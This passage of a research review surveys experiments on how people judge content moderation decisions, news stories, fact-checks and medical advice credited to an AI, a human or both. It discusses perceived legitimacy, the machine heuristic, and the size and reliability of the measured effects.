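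The difference between the two targets may not be real. Even if the true effects are the same, one can reach statistical significance while the other narrowly misses it. Showing that the target matters requires a direct test of the difference between the two effects. Wang and Kim also had several combinations of moderator, explanation and target in which a benefit could have appeared, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. The finding is worth testing again, but it doesn't give platforms a good reason to expect that "both" will be more acceptable in general.

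The joint decision did better than a *human* alone, which on its face shows the effect of adding an AI to a human moderator. It doesn't show that adding a human to an AI helped, which is what most people mean when they recommend human oversight. If an explanation would have benefited an AI alone just as much, the collaboration itself contributed nothing.

Unitary's claim of a broader advantage adds little to the case for joint labels. It says that participants in Molina and Sundar's experiment trusted the system more when AI and humans made the decision together. The abstract of *When AI moderates online content* mentions the gain from user feedback but none from joint moderation. Unitary also has a commercial interest, since it offers readers a guide to implementing "a hybrid AI-human model".

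### What "both" can mean

A joint label shows users that a human and an AI took part, but not what each did. Platforms divide the work in several ways, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to know whether a person considered their case.

According to *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, algorithms usually sort and categorise content first and carry out some steps automatically, while unclear or particularly sensitive cases go to human moderators. The label "our AI and our moderators" accurately describes this system as a whole, but it may be false of a particular decision. If the algorithm classifies a post as a clear violation and removes it, no moderator sees the post, though the person who posted it could reasonably believe from the label that one had.

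People can also find the content first, with a machine then helping to decide what to do with it. An example record in the European Commission's instructions for its transparency database describes content reported by a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports platforms must give priority. The record gives "No" for automated detection and "partially" for automated decision. A label that said only "both" would not distinguish this case from the usual arrangement.

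Users also can't tell from the label what happens when the moderators disagree. In 2024, Meta's Oversight Board decided a case about a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Meta's automated systems had flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence, and two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions. Specialists reviewed it again and found no violation, and the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the video up.

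Readers may fill in what a joint moderation label leaves out with their own assumptions, as Altay and Gilardi found they did with the label "AI-generated". One user may imagine a moderator who consults a tool, while another imagines an AI whose decisions an employee approves without reading. If the first user trusts the decision more and the second trusts it less, the average for "both" will be close to the averages for the human and the AI, as Wang and Kim found overall.

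Researchers could test this by replacing "both" with labels that describe the sequence, such as "An AI flagged this post and a moderator decided to remove it" or "A moderator reported this post and an AI decided to remove it". They would also need to ask participants who they thought had the final say. If trust varied with their answers, vague labels would partly explain the weak results for joint moderation. If trust stayed the same whatever the label, the human's role would seem to matter less to users than advocates of human oversight assume.

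Penn State quotes Sundar as saying that people who doubt AI moderation "should be fully informed about the extent of human involvement in the process". The label "both" falls well short of that, since it doesn't specify how much a human does. A platform might still have reason to keep the vaguer wording, because users who learn that a moderator checks only one in a hundred removals could trust the system less than users who read "both" and imagine a person reading every post.

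## Who may remove a post: perceived legitimacy on Facebook and TikTok

Molina and Sundar found that people trusted AI and human moderators equally, but someone can trust an AI system to recognise hate speech and still think it should not decide what people may post. The perceived legitimacy of AI moderators matters more as platforms replace human reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, aims to have AI do more than 90% of its review work for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

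### Questions borrowed from research on courts

Courts have a similar problem, since almost every ruling disappoints someone who then has to obey it. James Gibson, a political scientist who studies public support for courts, titled one of his papers "Legitimacy is for losers". People who win a case will accept almost any judge, so a court mainly needs the losers to accept that it had the right to rule.

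Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, adapted most of their questions from Gibson's surveys. Participants read a moderation decision and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with five statements about whoever had made it:

- I am satisfied with how it handled this decision.
- It is trustworthy.
- It can be fair and impartial.
- Facebook should keep using it.
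- It should be the authority that makes these decisions.

The researchers added the ratings into a score from 5 to 25. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.92 out of 1), which is the usual justification for combining them. But only the last statement is directly about the right to decide, and the first is close to a measure of whether the participant liked the result.

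### Contractors, algorithms, juries and experts

Pan and colleagues recruited 93 Facebook users in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each judged decisions about four posts, drawn from a set of nine that arguably incited violence, contained hate speech or spread misinformation. To choose the nine, the researchers collected 58 real posts, asked 56 other users whether each post should be removed, and looked for those that divided opinion most.

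Participants first said whether they wanted a post removed. They were then told whether Facebook had removed it or left it up, and who had decided. The researchers had chosen the outcome and the decision-maker at random, and told participants only at the end that the decisions were invented.

Each participant saw all four decision-makers once. The paid contractor worked for Facebook and had attended a training workshop. Facebook's engineers had built the algorithm and trained it on examples of posts that broke the rules. The jury was six randomly selected users, and the panel was six experts in content moderation, human rights and digital rights. Both groups had deliberated by video and decided unanimously.

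The table gives the legitimacy scores, adjusted for participants' views of the outcome, gender and politics. It also shows whom participants named when asked at the end to compare all four. Some named more than one, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

| Credited decision-maker | Legitimacy relative to the average of the four (points) | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
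|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Paid contractor | +0.09 | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| User jury | −0.55 | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |

The expert panel scored significantly higher than the algorithm (by 1.81 points) and the jury (by 1.68). No other difference was significant. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), a policy brief by the same researchers, also reports that participants saw experts as more legitimate than contractors, but the gap was about one point and could easily be due to chance.

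Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to score higher than the expert panel because it is more democratic. The two groups were the same size and followed the same procedure, so participants probably preferred the panel for its expertise. The gap between the panel and the algorithm is harder to interpret because the panel consisted of several human experts who all agreed, and any of these features could have raised its score. In written answers, 42% of participants supported the idea that groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators.

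Half the participants named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, usually because it has no beliefs or agenda. Yet slightly more people called it the least trustworthy than the most trustworthy. Those who trusted it least said that it lacks human understanding or performs badly. Participants' reasons match the positive and negative machine heuristics, and the algorithm's low legitimacy score suggests that impartiality alone doesn't make a moderator seem legitimate.

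Pan and colleagues also report that people accepted algorithms only conditionally, for example if humans oversaw them, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the 28 people who trusted the algorithm most, seven (25%) said that it had to be built fairly, three (11%) wanted checks on its decisions and two (7%) wanted appeals to a human. They raised these conditions unprompted, so more might have agreed if asked. But no one in the experiment saw an algorithm with human oversight, so the experiment can't show how much legitimacy oversight would add.

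### Agreeing with the outcome

Whether participants agreed with a decision (outcome alignment) affected its perceived legitimacy far more than who had made it. Pan and colleagues measured agreement on a five-point scale, and each step towards agreement added 1.87 points to the legitimacy score, about as much as replacing the algorithm with the expert panel. Moving from one end of the scale to the other added about 7.4 of the 20 possible points. Alignment alone accounted for 27% of the variation in scores.

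Because the outcome was random, this effect is easier to interpret than most links between opinions.

The satisfaction question somewhat inflates the effect of alignment. When Pan and colleagues analysed the five statements separately, satisfaction accounted for about a third of that effect and almost none of the differences between decision-makers. Without that statement, going from full disagreement to full agreement would still add about 4.9 of 16 points, roughly three times the 1.5 points added by replacing the algorithm with experts.

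The choice of posts also favoured alignment as an explanation for perceived legitimacy. Pan and colleagues selected posts that split opinion, so many participants were bound to disagree with a random decision. Most people would presumably agree about a plain case of spam, so differences in alignment would explain much less of the variation in legitimacy.

Pan and colleagues found that the experts' advantage in perceived legitimacy was about the same whether or not participants agreed with the decision. This doesn't support the idea that a good procedure helps most when people dislike the result, but with a sample of 93, the study could have missed a modest difference.

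A preregistered experiment with TikTok users tested the same idea in Indonesia (304 people) and Pakistan (303). *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* used morally, emotionally and politically charged content. It varied whether an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society organisation made the decision, and whether users could contest it. Outcome alignment again had the most consistent effect in both countries. The choice of decision-maker and the option to contest had little effect of their own, with only marginal benefits in Indonesia.

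The source mattered surprisingly little given that one of the options was the government, and the politics of moderation in the two countries may help to explain why. Liu's Oxford thesis, *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, includes survey experiments on these factors in both countries. Liu argues that governments there politicise moderation while TikTok presents it as apolitical, so nobody is clearly accountable. Users who doubt that the named decision-maker is in charge have little reason to let the name affect their judgement.

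Being able to contest a decision did matter when an algorithm made it. Perceived legitimacy was highest when users could contest the decision and agreed with it, but it dropped significantly when they could contest it and disagreed. Research on procedural justice would predict otherwise, since people generally find a process fairer if they can state their case, even when they lose. Perhaps users who like the decision take the offer of appeal as a sign of care, while those who dislike it take the offer as the platform's admission that the algorithm makes mistakes.

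This result needs replication before anyone builds on it. The study had 16 combinations (four sources, with or without a chance to contest, and a welcome or unwelcome outcome) for about 300 people in each country. An appeal that users only read about may also differ greatly from a real one. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Are studied people who had lost posts or accounts and found serious gaps in the platforms' automated appeals.

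### An algorithm against an employee

Pan and colleagues' comparison of the algorithm with the contractor is the closest to the choice Meta is now making, but it was inconclusive. The algorithm scored 0.78 points lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points lower to 0.4 higher. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) got a clearer result from a much larger experiment, reported in *Common sense or censorship*, which surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. The samples resembled each country's internet users in age, gender and education.

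Participants saw a post containing profanity or hate speech, followed by a notice that the platform had removed it. The notice attributed the removal to an algorithm called ModerHate or a member of the moderation team called John (Joost in the Netherlands, Pedro in Portugal). It either said only that the post broke the rules, linked to the community guidelines, or named the specific violation. Participants then rated the removal on seven-point scales for legitimacy, trust, transparency, and the fairness of the process and the outcome.

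The human moderator's legitimacy score was 0.02 points higher than the algorithm's when the post was profane and the notice gave no reason. The margin of error was about 0.2 points either way, so a large penalty for the algorithm is unlikely in that case. Trust and both kinds of fairness did not differ significantly either. People also did not prefer a human for hate speech, which requires more judgement than profanity. This counts against Min Kyung Lee's account, at least when people can see the post and the removal looks correct.

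The only clear difference was in perceived transparency, where the algorithm scored higher. When the notice gave no reason, participants rated the algorithm at 4.90 and the human at 4.66. The ratings were nearly equal when the notice included a link or a specific reason. Better information can't explain the algorithm's advantage, because both groups received equally little when no reason was given. The names may be partly responsible, since "ModerHate" hints at the system's purpose, while "John" gives no clue to how he moderates.

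Compared with giving no reason, linking to the guidelines lowered trust by 0.26 points and the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.28 when the moderator was an algorithm. When the moderator was human, the link made almost no difference to fairness. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect algorithms to give them personalised information, so a general page disappoints them. The link may also have made the algorithm seem unable to identify which rule the post had broken. Giving the specific reason avoided these drops, although it improved only transparency.

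Facebook paid for the study through an unrestricted gift, and the researchers say the company had no part in it. They preregistered their hypotheses and predicted that algorithms would do worse on trust, transparency and legitimacy, so the results favourable to AI went against their expectations.

### Which humans?

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that people see experts, juries and employees very differently, even though all are human. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) examined these differences in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, a nationally representative survey of 3,000 Americans. Each participant rated 20 possible bodies that would decide whether online content was "harmfully misleading". Participants answered slightly modified versions of Pan and colleagues' five questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers.

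Whether people agree with a decision strongly affects how legitimate they find it, so Martel and colleagues told all participants to suppose that they disagreed. The survey therefore measured perceived legitimacy under that assumption, which explains why the scores were low overall.

Three experts in the relevant subject, such as health professionals for medical claims, scored 4.17 for legitimacy. Professional fact-checkers scored about the same, and journalists scored 0.45 points lower. A computer algorithm scored 1.20 points below the experts. Three randomly chosen users of the platform, who had no qualifications and did not confer, scored slightly better, at 1.02 points below the experts. The head of the company scored slightly worse, at 1.39 points below the experts, about level with a coin flip.

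Juries of ordinary people were seen as more legitimate when they were larger, when their members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when they discussed the content. A nationally representative jury of 30 that had passed the test and discussed the content scored 4.21, as high as subject experts who worked without discussion. Increasing the jury from 30 to 3,000 did not raise the score further. The difference between a weak and a strong human panel was therefore about as large as the difference between the algorithm and the experts.

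Republicans and Democrats differed mainly in how they rated experts. Republicans rated expert panels lower than Democrats did, and preferred the best lay juries to expert panels. The two parties gave similar ratings to the group of options that included the algorithm. The algorithm's disadvantage against experts was therefore smaller among Republicans, because they thought less of experts.

### Does crediting a machine lower legitimacy?

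People see an algorithm as a less legitimate moderator than a panel of experts. Both American studies that compared them found a clear gap, and Martel and colleagues' sample was large enough to leave little doubt about its direction. Its size is less certain, at about 9% of the scale for Pan and colleagues and 20% for Martel and colleagues. Martel's participants judged moderators in the abstract, from a list of features that showed "NA" for the algorithm's size, qualifications and discussion, which may have drawn attention to what it lacked. Pan's participants saw a particular post, so their opinion of the decision could have affected their ratings more than their opinion of who had made it.

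The evidence doesn't support the claim that people generally see AI moderators as less legitimate than ordinary platform employees. Gonçalves and colleagues found almost no difference in legitimacy, and Pan and colleagues couldn't tell whether there was one. For a large platform, this comparison is more useful than one with expert panels, because a panel of six experts can't deliberate over millions of posts a day. Martel and colleagues left paid moderators out of their survey, so their results are better evidence of what the public would prefer than of what it would lose if a company replaced its reviewers with AI.

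All four experiments used invented decisions about other people's posts. Asking people to suppose that they disagree with a decision is also a weak substitute for a real grievance. Someone may sincerely say they would accept an expert panel's decision, then reject it when the panel removes something they care about. Only Pan's experiment and the TikTok experiment used actual content to test whether the source of an unwelcome decision softened people's reaction to it. Neither found that it generally did, and both had small samples.

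AI could also gain or lose legitimacy through outcome alignment, by making decisions that people agree with more or less often. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers when enforcing its rules, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find wrongful removals harder to reverse than before. If Meta is right, users should have fewer reasons to object, whoever the notice credits with the decision. But Meta counts mistakes against its own rules. People disagreed about whether the posts in Pan's experiment should come down at all, so many users would think a system had decided wrongly on posts like those even if it applied every rule correctly.

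## News stories and fact-checks credited to AI

Algorithms have written routine news about sport, weather and finance for about a decade. Researchers have run enough studies of AI bylines on news stories to pool the results, which isn't yet possible for moderation notices. In an early meta-analysis, *Automated Journalism*, Graefe and Bohlken (2020) combined 12 studies with 4,473 participants and found no overall difference in credibility between automated and human-written news.

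### How small the penalty is

Two later meta-analyses, which average the effects from many studies, found that an AI byline lowers a story's credibility somewhat. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) reviewed 30 experiments and found that machine authorship had a small negative effect on credibility but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news more generally. Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 effects from 31 studies and found a small but significant drop in the credibility of both the source and the message. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

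In an experiment reported in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, Waddell (2025) had 820 Americans read a news story credited to either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". On a seven-point credibility scale, the story averaged 5.24 with the human byline and 5.04 with the algorithm's. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.37 points. The observed gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, slightly below the 0.2 conventionally called "small". If one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the human byline would give the higher rating about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the byline made no difference.

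In their experiments on headlines, Altay and Gilardi measured how accurate people thought the headlines were and how willing they were to share them. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered these combined ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whereas labelling it as false lowered them by 9.33, so readers did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

A simple count of studies gives a different impression from the meta-analyses. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty for crediting news to AI. Of the 28 with a usable result on credibility, 9 found effects that were mixed or depended on circumstances, 8 found none, 6 favoured the AI and 5 favoured the human.

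A small penalty could explain much of this disagreement. The median study in the review had about 336 participants. If half of them saw each byline and the true penalty were 0.15 standard deviations, the study would have only about a 28% chance of detecting it, so most studies of that size would report no difference. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 1,400 participants.

Small samples don't explain the six studies that favoured AI, however. If the penalty were the same everywhere, a study of that size would almost never find a significant advantage for AI. Some of the six may have found one by testing many outcomes, but an AI byline probably helps in some settings. Licenji and Hoxha mention routine reporting, where readers may see automation as objective or efficient.

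Results for AI look less favourable on trust in the author or outlet than on the credibility of the story. Of the 15 studies with a usable result on trust, 6 found no effect, 5 found mixed or conditional effects, 4 found lower trust and none found higher trust. Licenji and Hoxha suggest that readers can believe a particular story and still not want a machine to be responsible for journalism. In Pan and colleagues' study, Facebook users similarly distinguished between an algorithm's impartiality and its legitimacy.

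### Topic and the text's actual author

The evidence is inconsistent on whether an AI label reduces trust more in political stories, which seem to need judgement, than in reports of temperatures or share prices. It is also inconsistent on whether the effect depends on who actually wrote the story. It might, since a false label may clash with the way the story reads.

| Study | Effect of topic | Effect of who actually wrote the text |
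|---|---|---|
| Wang and Huang (30 experiments) | AI byline hurt evaluations more for socio-political than environmental news | AI byline hurt evaluations more when a machine wrote the text |
| Kim and colleagues (31 studies) | Trend in the expected direction for value-laden topics, not significant | AI byline hurt credibility more when a human wrote the text |
| Waddell (820 people) | None found when political claims were added | Not tested |
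| Altay and Gilardi (4,976 people) | Not tested | AI label lowered ratings of both human and AI headlines |

The two meta-analyses could both be right about the actual author, although they seem to contradict each other, because they report the difference for separate outcomes. Wang and Huang found it in general evaluations of the news, and Kim and colleagues found it in credibility. A reader who learns that a machine wrote a stiff, formulaic story may like it even less, while a reader who is told that a machine wrote a story full of interviews and interpretation may wonder whether any of it happened.

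Both differences may also have little to do with authorship. A meta-analysis compares existing studies, and those that used human-written stories may differ from the rest in their topics, countries or dates. Altay and Gilardi avoided this problem by preparing a human and a ChatGPT version of the same 16 headlines and randomly varying which version people saw. The AI label lowered ratings of both versions. For headlines at least, this is better evidence than a comparison across studies, and it suggests that the actual author has little effect on the size of the penalty.

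The penalty also does not seem to be a reaction to bad writing. When Altay and Gilardi showed headlines without labels, people rated the ChatGPT versions 0.23 points more accurate on a six-point scale. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, a study of 27 European countries, AI-generated news also scored very slightly higher than human-generated news (2.40 against 2.34).

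Waddell's experiment tests the effect of topic more directly than either meta-analysis. Some participants read a plain report on the weather or the stock market. Others read the same report with a contentious claim added, either that the temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies had lifted the market. The algorithm's disadvantage in credibility was about the same with and without the added claims, and participants' own views on the issue made no significant difference. The climate example also complicates Wang and Huang's contrast between socio-political and environmental news, because an environmental story in the United States can easily be socio-political too.

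Political topics may also affect trust in AI bylines in two opposing ways. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), an experiment with political news, found that people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but thought the AI journalists were less biased. If a contentious topic makes readers care more about both bias and judgement, the two effects could offset each other, and average trust in the AI byline would hardly change.

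### Bylines that readers overlook or misread

Waddell also tested whether people notice a byline. Before reading the story, half the participants were shown an instruction for at least five seconds stating whether a human or an algorithm had written it. At least 97% of them later identified the author correctly. Without the instruction, no more than 53% did, mainly because many could not remember the author.

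The credibility penalty appeared only among people who had seen the instruction. Without it, ratings were nearly the same for the human and algorithm bylines. This is a good reason to distrust older experiments that found no effect but never checked whether participants had read the byline. The penalty may also be smaller on a real news site than in an experiment that draws attention to the author. But the instruction may have exaggerated the penalty by revealing that the study was about authorship, which could have led some participants to answer as they thought the researcher expected.

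Waddell concludes that news organisations can credit AI openly with little risk of lowering readers' opinion of them. Part of the reason is that about half the readers don't notice the credit, which also means that it does little for transparency.

The credibility score averaged ratings for accuracy, authenticity and believability. Under the algorithm's byline, authenticity fell by 0.43 points, which accounts for about 70% of the total penalty. Accuracy fell by 0.10 and believability by 0.08, and neither drop was significant. Readers may have taken "authentic" to mean "written by a person", in which case they could rate an algorithm's weather report as less authentic without doubting the temperatures.

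Participants also rated the story as less trustworthy when they believed an algorithm had written it (4.57 against 5.10 among those who saw the instruction). The other nine of the eleven separate ratings showed no significant overall difference. The authenticity result remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, but the overall trustworthiness result does not.

Readers who notice an AI label can still misunderstand it. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants one of three definitions of "AI-generated". In the weakest, AI had only made the text clearer and adapted its style; in the middle one, it had written a first draft; and in the strongest, it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label made people more sceptical only if they read the strongest definition or none.

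Because the definitions changed what participants believed, the experiment is strong evidence that the assumption of full automation causes the penalty. The finding also fits Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, where people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". A newsroom that uses AI only to polish its reporters' copy would therefore lose credibility unnecessarily by labelling that copy "AI-generated", and would also mislead its readers.

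### Does the byline work through the machine heuristic?

If the positive machine heuristic were the main influence on readers, an AI byline should raise credibility. Waddell tested this path by asking participants whether they agreed that a news story written by an algorithm must be objective and must be free of bias. They mostly did not, with an average of 2.89 out of 7. Waddell also measured how biased they thought the story was. The results can be put into the formula for a label's total effect:

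total effect = −0.27 + (0.20 × 0.10) + (−0.09 × −0.43) = −0.21

The first product, the path through the heuristic, contributed only 0.02 points. The algorithm's byline raised agreement with the heuristic by 0.20 points, which was not significant, and each point of agreement was associated with only 0.10 points more credibility. The path through perceived bias contributed 0.04 points, which was also not significant. Almost all of the effect is the −0.27, which arose in some way that Waddell did not measure.

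The negative machine heuristic could be part of that remainder, since the questionnaire had no statements about machines lacking judgement or feeling. The experiment is good evidence that the positive belief did little for the algorithm's credibility, but it can't show whether a negative belief lowered it. The wording also set a high bar for agreement, since someone can think that algorithms are usually more objective than reporters without agreeing that whatever an algorithm writes *must* be objective.

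A smaller experiment, *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026), showed 233 people a short tweet, either accurate or inaccurate, from the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. Whether the profile was human or AI made no significant difference, though people who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and objective, and the information as more accurate.

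This correlation does not show that the AI label affects ratings through the heuristic. For that, the label would have to strengthen the belief that machines are objective or bring it to mind, and Jung and colleagues found only that the belief and the ratings were correlated. The same correlation would appear if some people are more trusting than others, because trusting people tend both to agree that machines are objective and to believe a tweet, whoever posted it.

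Sundar and Kim's result for travellers avoided this problem, because belief in the heuristic mattered only when the agent was a machine. Jung and colleagues found something similar in a later analysis, where the human and AI profiles received different ratings only among strong believers. But they had not planned this analysis, and it divided an already small sample, so the finding is a reason to run another experiment with the prediction stated beforehand.

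Jung and colleagues found no effect of the label, which they interpret as a sign that people now notice whether a source is human or AI but no longer let it change their evaluations. But with about 116 people per profile, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than a third of a standard deviation. It would usually have missed a penalty of the size the meta-analyses describe as small.

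### Fact-checks by a human or an AI

Liao and colleagues tested whether a machine's supposed strengths and weaknesses matter more for some fact-checking verdicts than for others. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, the 291 participants saw six headlines as simulated social media posts in an app called FactDeck, which credited the fact-checks to either an AI system or human fact-checkers.

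It also varied the reason given for the verdict. Evidence-based verdicts cited information that contradicted the post, feature-based verdicts cited suspicious or unusual wording, and "black box" verdicts gave no reason. For example, one participant might learn that an AI had marked a post as false because of its wording, while another learned that a human had marked the same post as false because a reliable source contradicted it.

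Overall, people trusted the AI and the human fact-checkers about equally. Participants applied both machine heuristics, assuming that the AI was objective and accurate, which raised their trust, and that it lacked human judgement, which lowered it. Mengqi Liao told Penn State that the two views offset each other, which may be why studies that compare only overall trust get inconsistent results.

The method of checking affected these beliefs as the theory predicts. Liao and colleagues report that participants were more likely to draw on the belief that machines lack human judgement when the verdict rested on evidence. According to Penn State, participants tended to trust AI more to spot red flags in posts and humans more to piece evidence together. This pattern is stronger evidence for the heuristics than the finding that average trust was equal.

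The equal averages don't rule out a small difference in trust. About 145 people saw each kind of fact-checker, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation. If crediting a fact-check to AI reduced trust by as little as crediting a news story to AI does, the experiment would probably still have found equal trust. Only about 49 people saw each combination of checker and method, so it was even less able to measure how much the gap in trust changes from one method to another.

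Users understood evidence-based verdicts better than feature-based ones and preferred some explanation to none, but the evidence-based verdicts also made them doubt whether a machine could do the job. A platform could avoid that doubt by having its AI point to odd phrasing instead, but users would then be trusting the AI for a worse reason, since careful liars can write well and honest people often don't. Sundar told Penn State that AI can sift evidence from many sources much more efficiently than people can. If so, platforms would do better to show users the evidence and let them check it, even if users trust the AI less at first.

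### What a joint fact-checker gained

Zhang, Fang and Pan's experiment with 480 people included fact-checks credited jointly to a human and an AI, which Liao and colleagues had left out. The fact-checks covered either health or society and corrected misinformation either with facts or by pointing out faulty logic. People thought the AI's fact-checks were of lower quality than the human's and had more negative attitudes towards them. Collaboration between a human and an AI raised perceived quality, but Zhang and colleagues report no matching gain in attitudes.

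Zhang and colleagues found lower ratings for the AI, while Liao and colleagues found equal trust. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Supplying the right facts and exposing bad reasoning both seem to need judgement, and neither resembles searching for suspicious wording, which Liao's participants thought machines were good at. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person can trust a checker's verdict but still think its explanation is poor.

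The joint source's advantage is harder to explain. Both the AI label and the joint label evoked a stronger machine heuristic than the human label did, so the heuristic alone can't explain why the AI label lowered perceived quality and the joint label raised it. The most likely explanation that the theory allows is that naming a human kept the negative heuristic from coming to mind. That would fit Altay and Gilardi's finding that people object much more to full automation than to assistance.

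Wang and Kim also found a similar gain for joint moderation, but it depended on an explanation. Zhang's fact-checks always gave one, based on either facts or logic. Perhaps people value the combination of human and AI when they can see work that the two might have shared.

The size of the gain remains uncertain, and the experiment had about 40 people in each of its 12 combinations. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI label's effect on the machine heuristic depended on how much people already appreciated algorithms. Social topics also strengthened the heuristic more than health topics did, which they had not expected. People may especially want an impartial machine when they suspect that human checkers have taken a side. A platform would have to consider these differences between participants and topics.

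### Is a machine more welcome as a checker than as an author?

Comparing bylines with fact-checks across separate studies is risky because the studies differ in many other ways. Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both in one experiment in *AI Agency in Fact‐Checking*. They showed 506 people in Beijing a social media post with a conspiracy theory about either a plane crash in China or the drug company Pfizer. The post named an AI or a human journalist as its author and carried a warning, from either an AI or a human fact-checker, that the article might contain unverified information.

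Neither label significantly changed how credible people found the article. For the author label, the effects of two opposing beliefs nearly cancelled out, as in the invented example of cancelling shortcuts. Crediting the article to an AI made people think more of a machine's accuracy, which raised credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It also made them think more of a machine's lack of human understanding, which lowered credibility by 0.21 points.

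Crediting the warning to an AI also strengthened both beliefs. The positive belief went with a stronger intention to correct other people's views about the article, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The negative belief, that the AI checker lacked human understanding, had no significant effect on that intention or on the article's credibility, so people apparently didn't hold it against the warning.

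The difference between the two roles is suggestive, but the links from belief to outcome are again only correlations. In total, the intention to correct others was 0.03 points higher with an AI checker than with a human one. Among people with little inclination towards conspiracy theories, the AI checker's direct effect was negative. Every participant saw a warning, so Lan and colleagues could compare the two checkers but could not tell whether either warning worked.

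*Perceiving AI Intervention Does Not Compromise the Persuasive Effect of Fact-Checking* reports three experiments with 3,978 participants in total. Fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones even when people knew that AI had been involved, and even if they did not view AI favourably beforehand. In some cases, knowing about the AI also led Republicans to see less political bias in the fact-check.

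People may see a fact-checker as less biased without being more persuaded by it. In two large experiments in the United States and Britain, AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026). Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation. On its own, Molina and Sundar's finding that conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation would suggest the opposite pattern.

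AI therefore seems to do somewhat better as a fact-checker than as an author, when judged by whether people accept what it tells them. An AI byline makes a story slightly less credible, while crediting fact-checks to AI has not made them less persuasive and has sometimes made them more so. The advantage disappears when people rate the fact-checks themselves, as Zhang's participants rated the AI's lower. There is no meta-analysis of fact-checkers yet to compare with those of bylines.

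The checker may have the easier task. A story succeeds only if readers believe it, but a warning can succeed by raising doubt, even among readers who have a low opinion of whoever issued it. This would apply equally to an AI's correct and mistaken verdicts. If it flagged a true story as false, readers who thought machines weigh evidence poorly might still believe the story less.

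## Medical advice credited to a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI

Bad medical advice can harm a patient who follows it, while wrongly doubting a fact-check usually does little harm. Few patients can check an answer about their own symptoms, so they have good reason to care who gave it.

### Identical advice under three labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, each with one question from a layperson and one reply. The topics were giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave) and acid reflux. The researchers credited the replies to a human physician, an AI or both, and each participant saw only one of these labels.

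The replies were the same under every label. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted them, the researchers edited and expanded them, and a physician checked them. The joint label was therefore the most accurate of the three.

The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. They rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 more empathic when it was credited to a doctor than when it was credited to an AI. The differences were almost the same when comparing a doctor with a doctor using AI, at 0.29 for reliability and 0.26 for empathy. The label did not significantly affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

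This penalty is nearly twice the 0.15 standard deviations that Waddell found for an algorithm's byline on a news story, but it is modest. In a random pair of readers, one from each version, the one who saw the human label would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time.

The second study repeated the experiment with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and also asked how willing they would be to follow the advice. According to a poster by Reis and colleagues, the AI and joint labels each lowered ratings on five-point scales by at least 0.13 points for empathy, 0.22 for reliability and 0.18 for willingness, compared with the human label. The drop in willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations. Ratings of comprehensibility differed by no more than 0.03 points.

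The second study excluded 137 people who misremembered the label, which could have exaggerated the penalty by leaving only attentive participants. The exclusion is unlikely to explain the result, though, because the first study found much the same pattern without it.

The comprehensibility ratings suggest that people did not simply mark the AI down on everything. Readers can judge for themselves whether a reply is clear, but they usually have to infer, partly from its source, whether it is correct and whether the writer cares about the patient.

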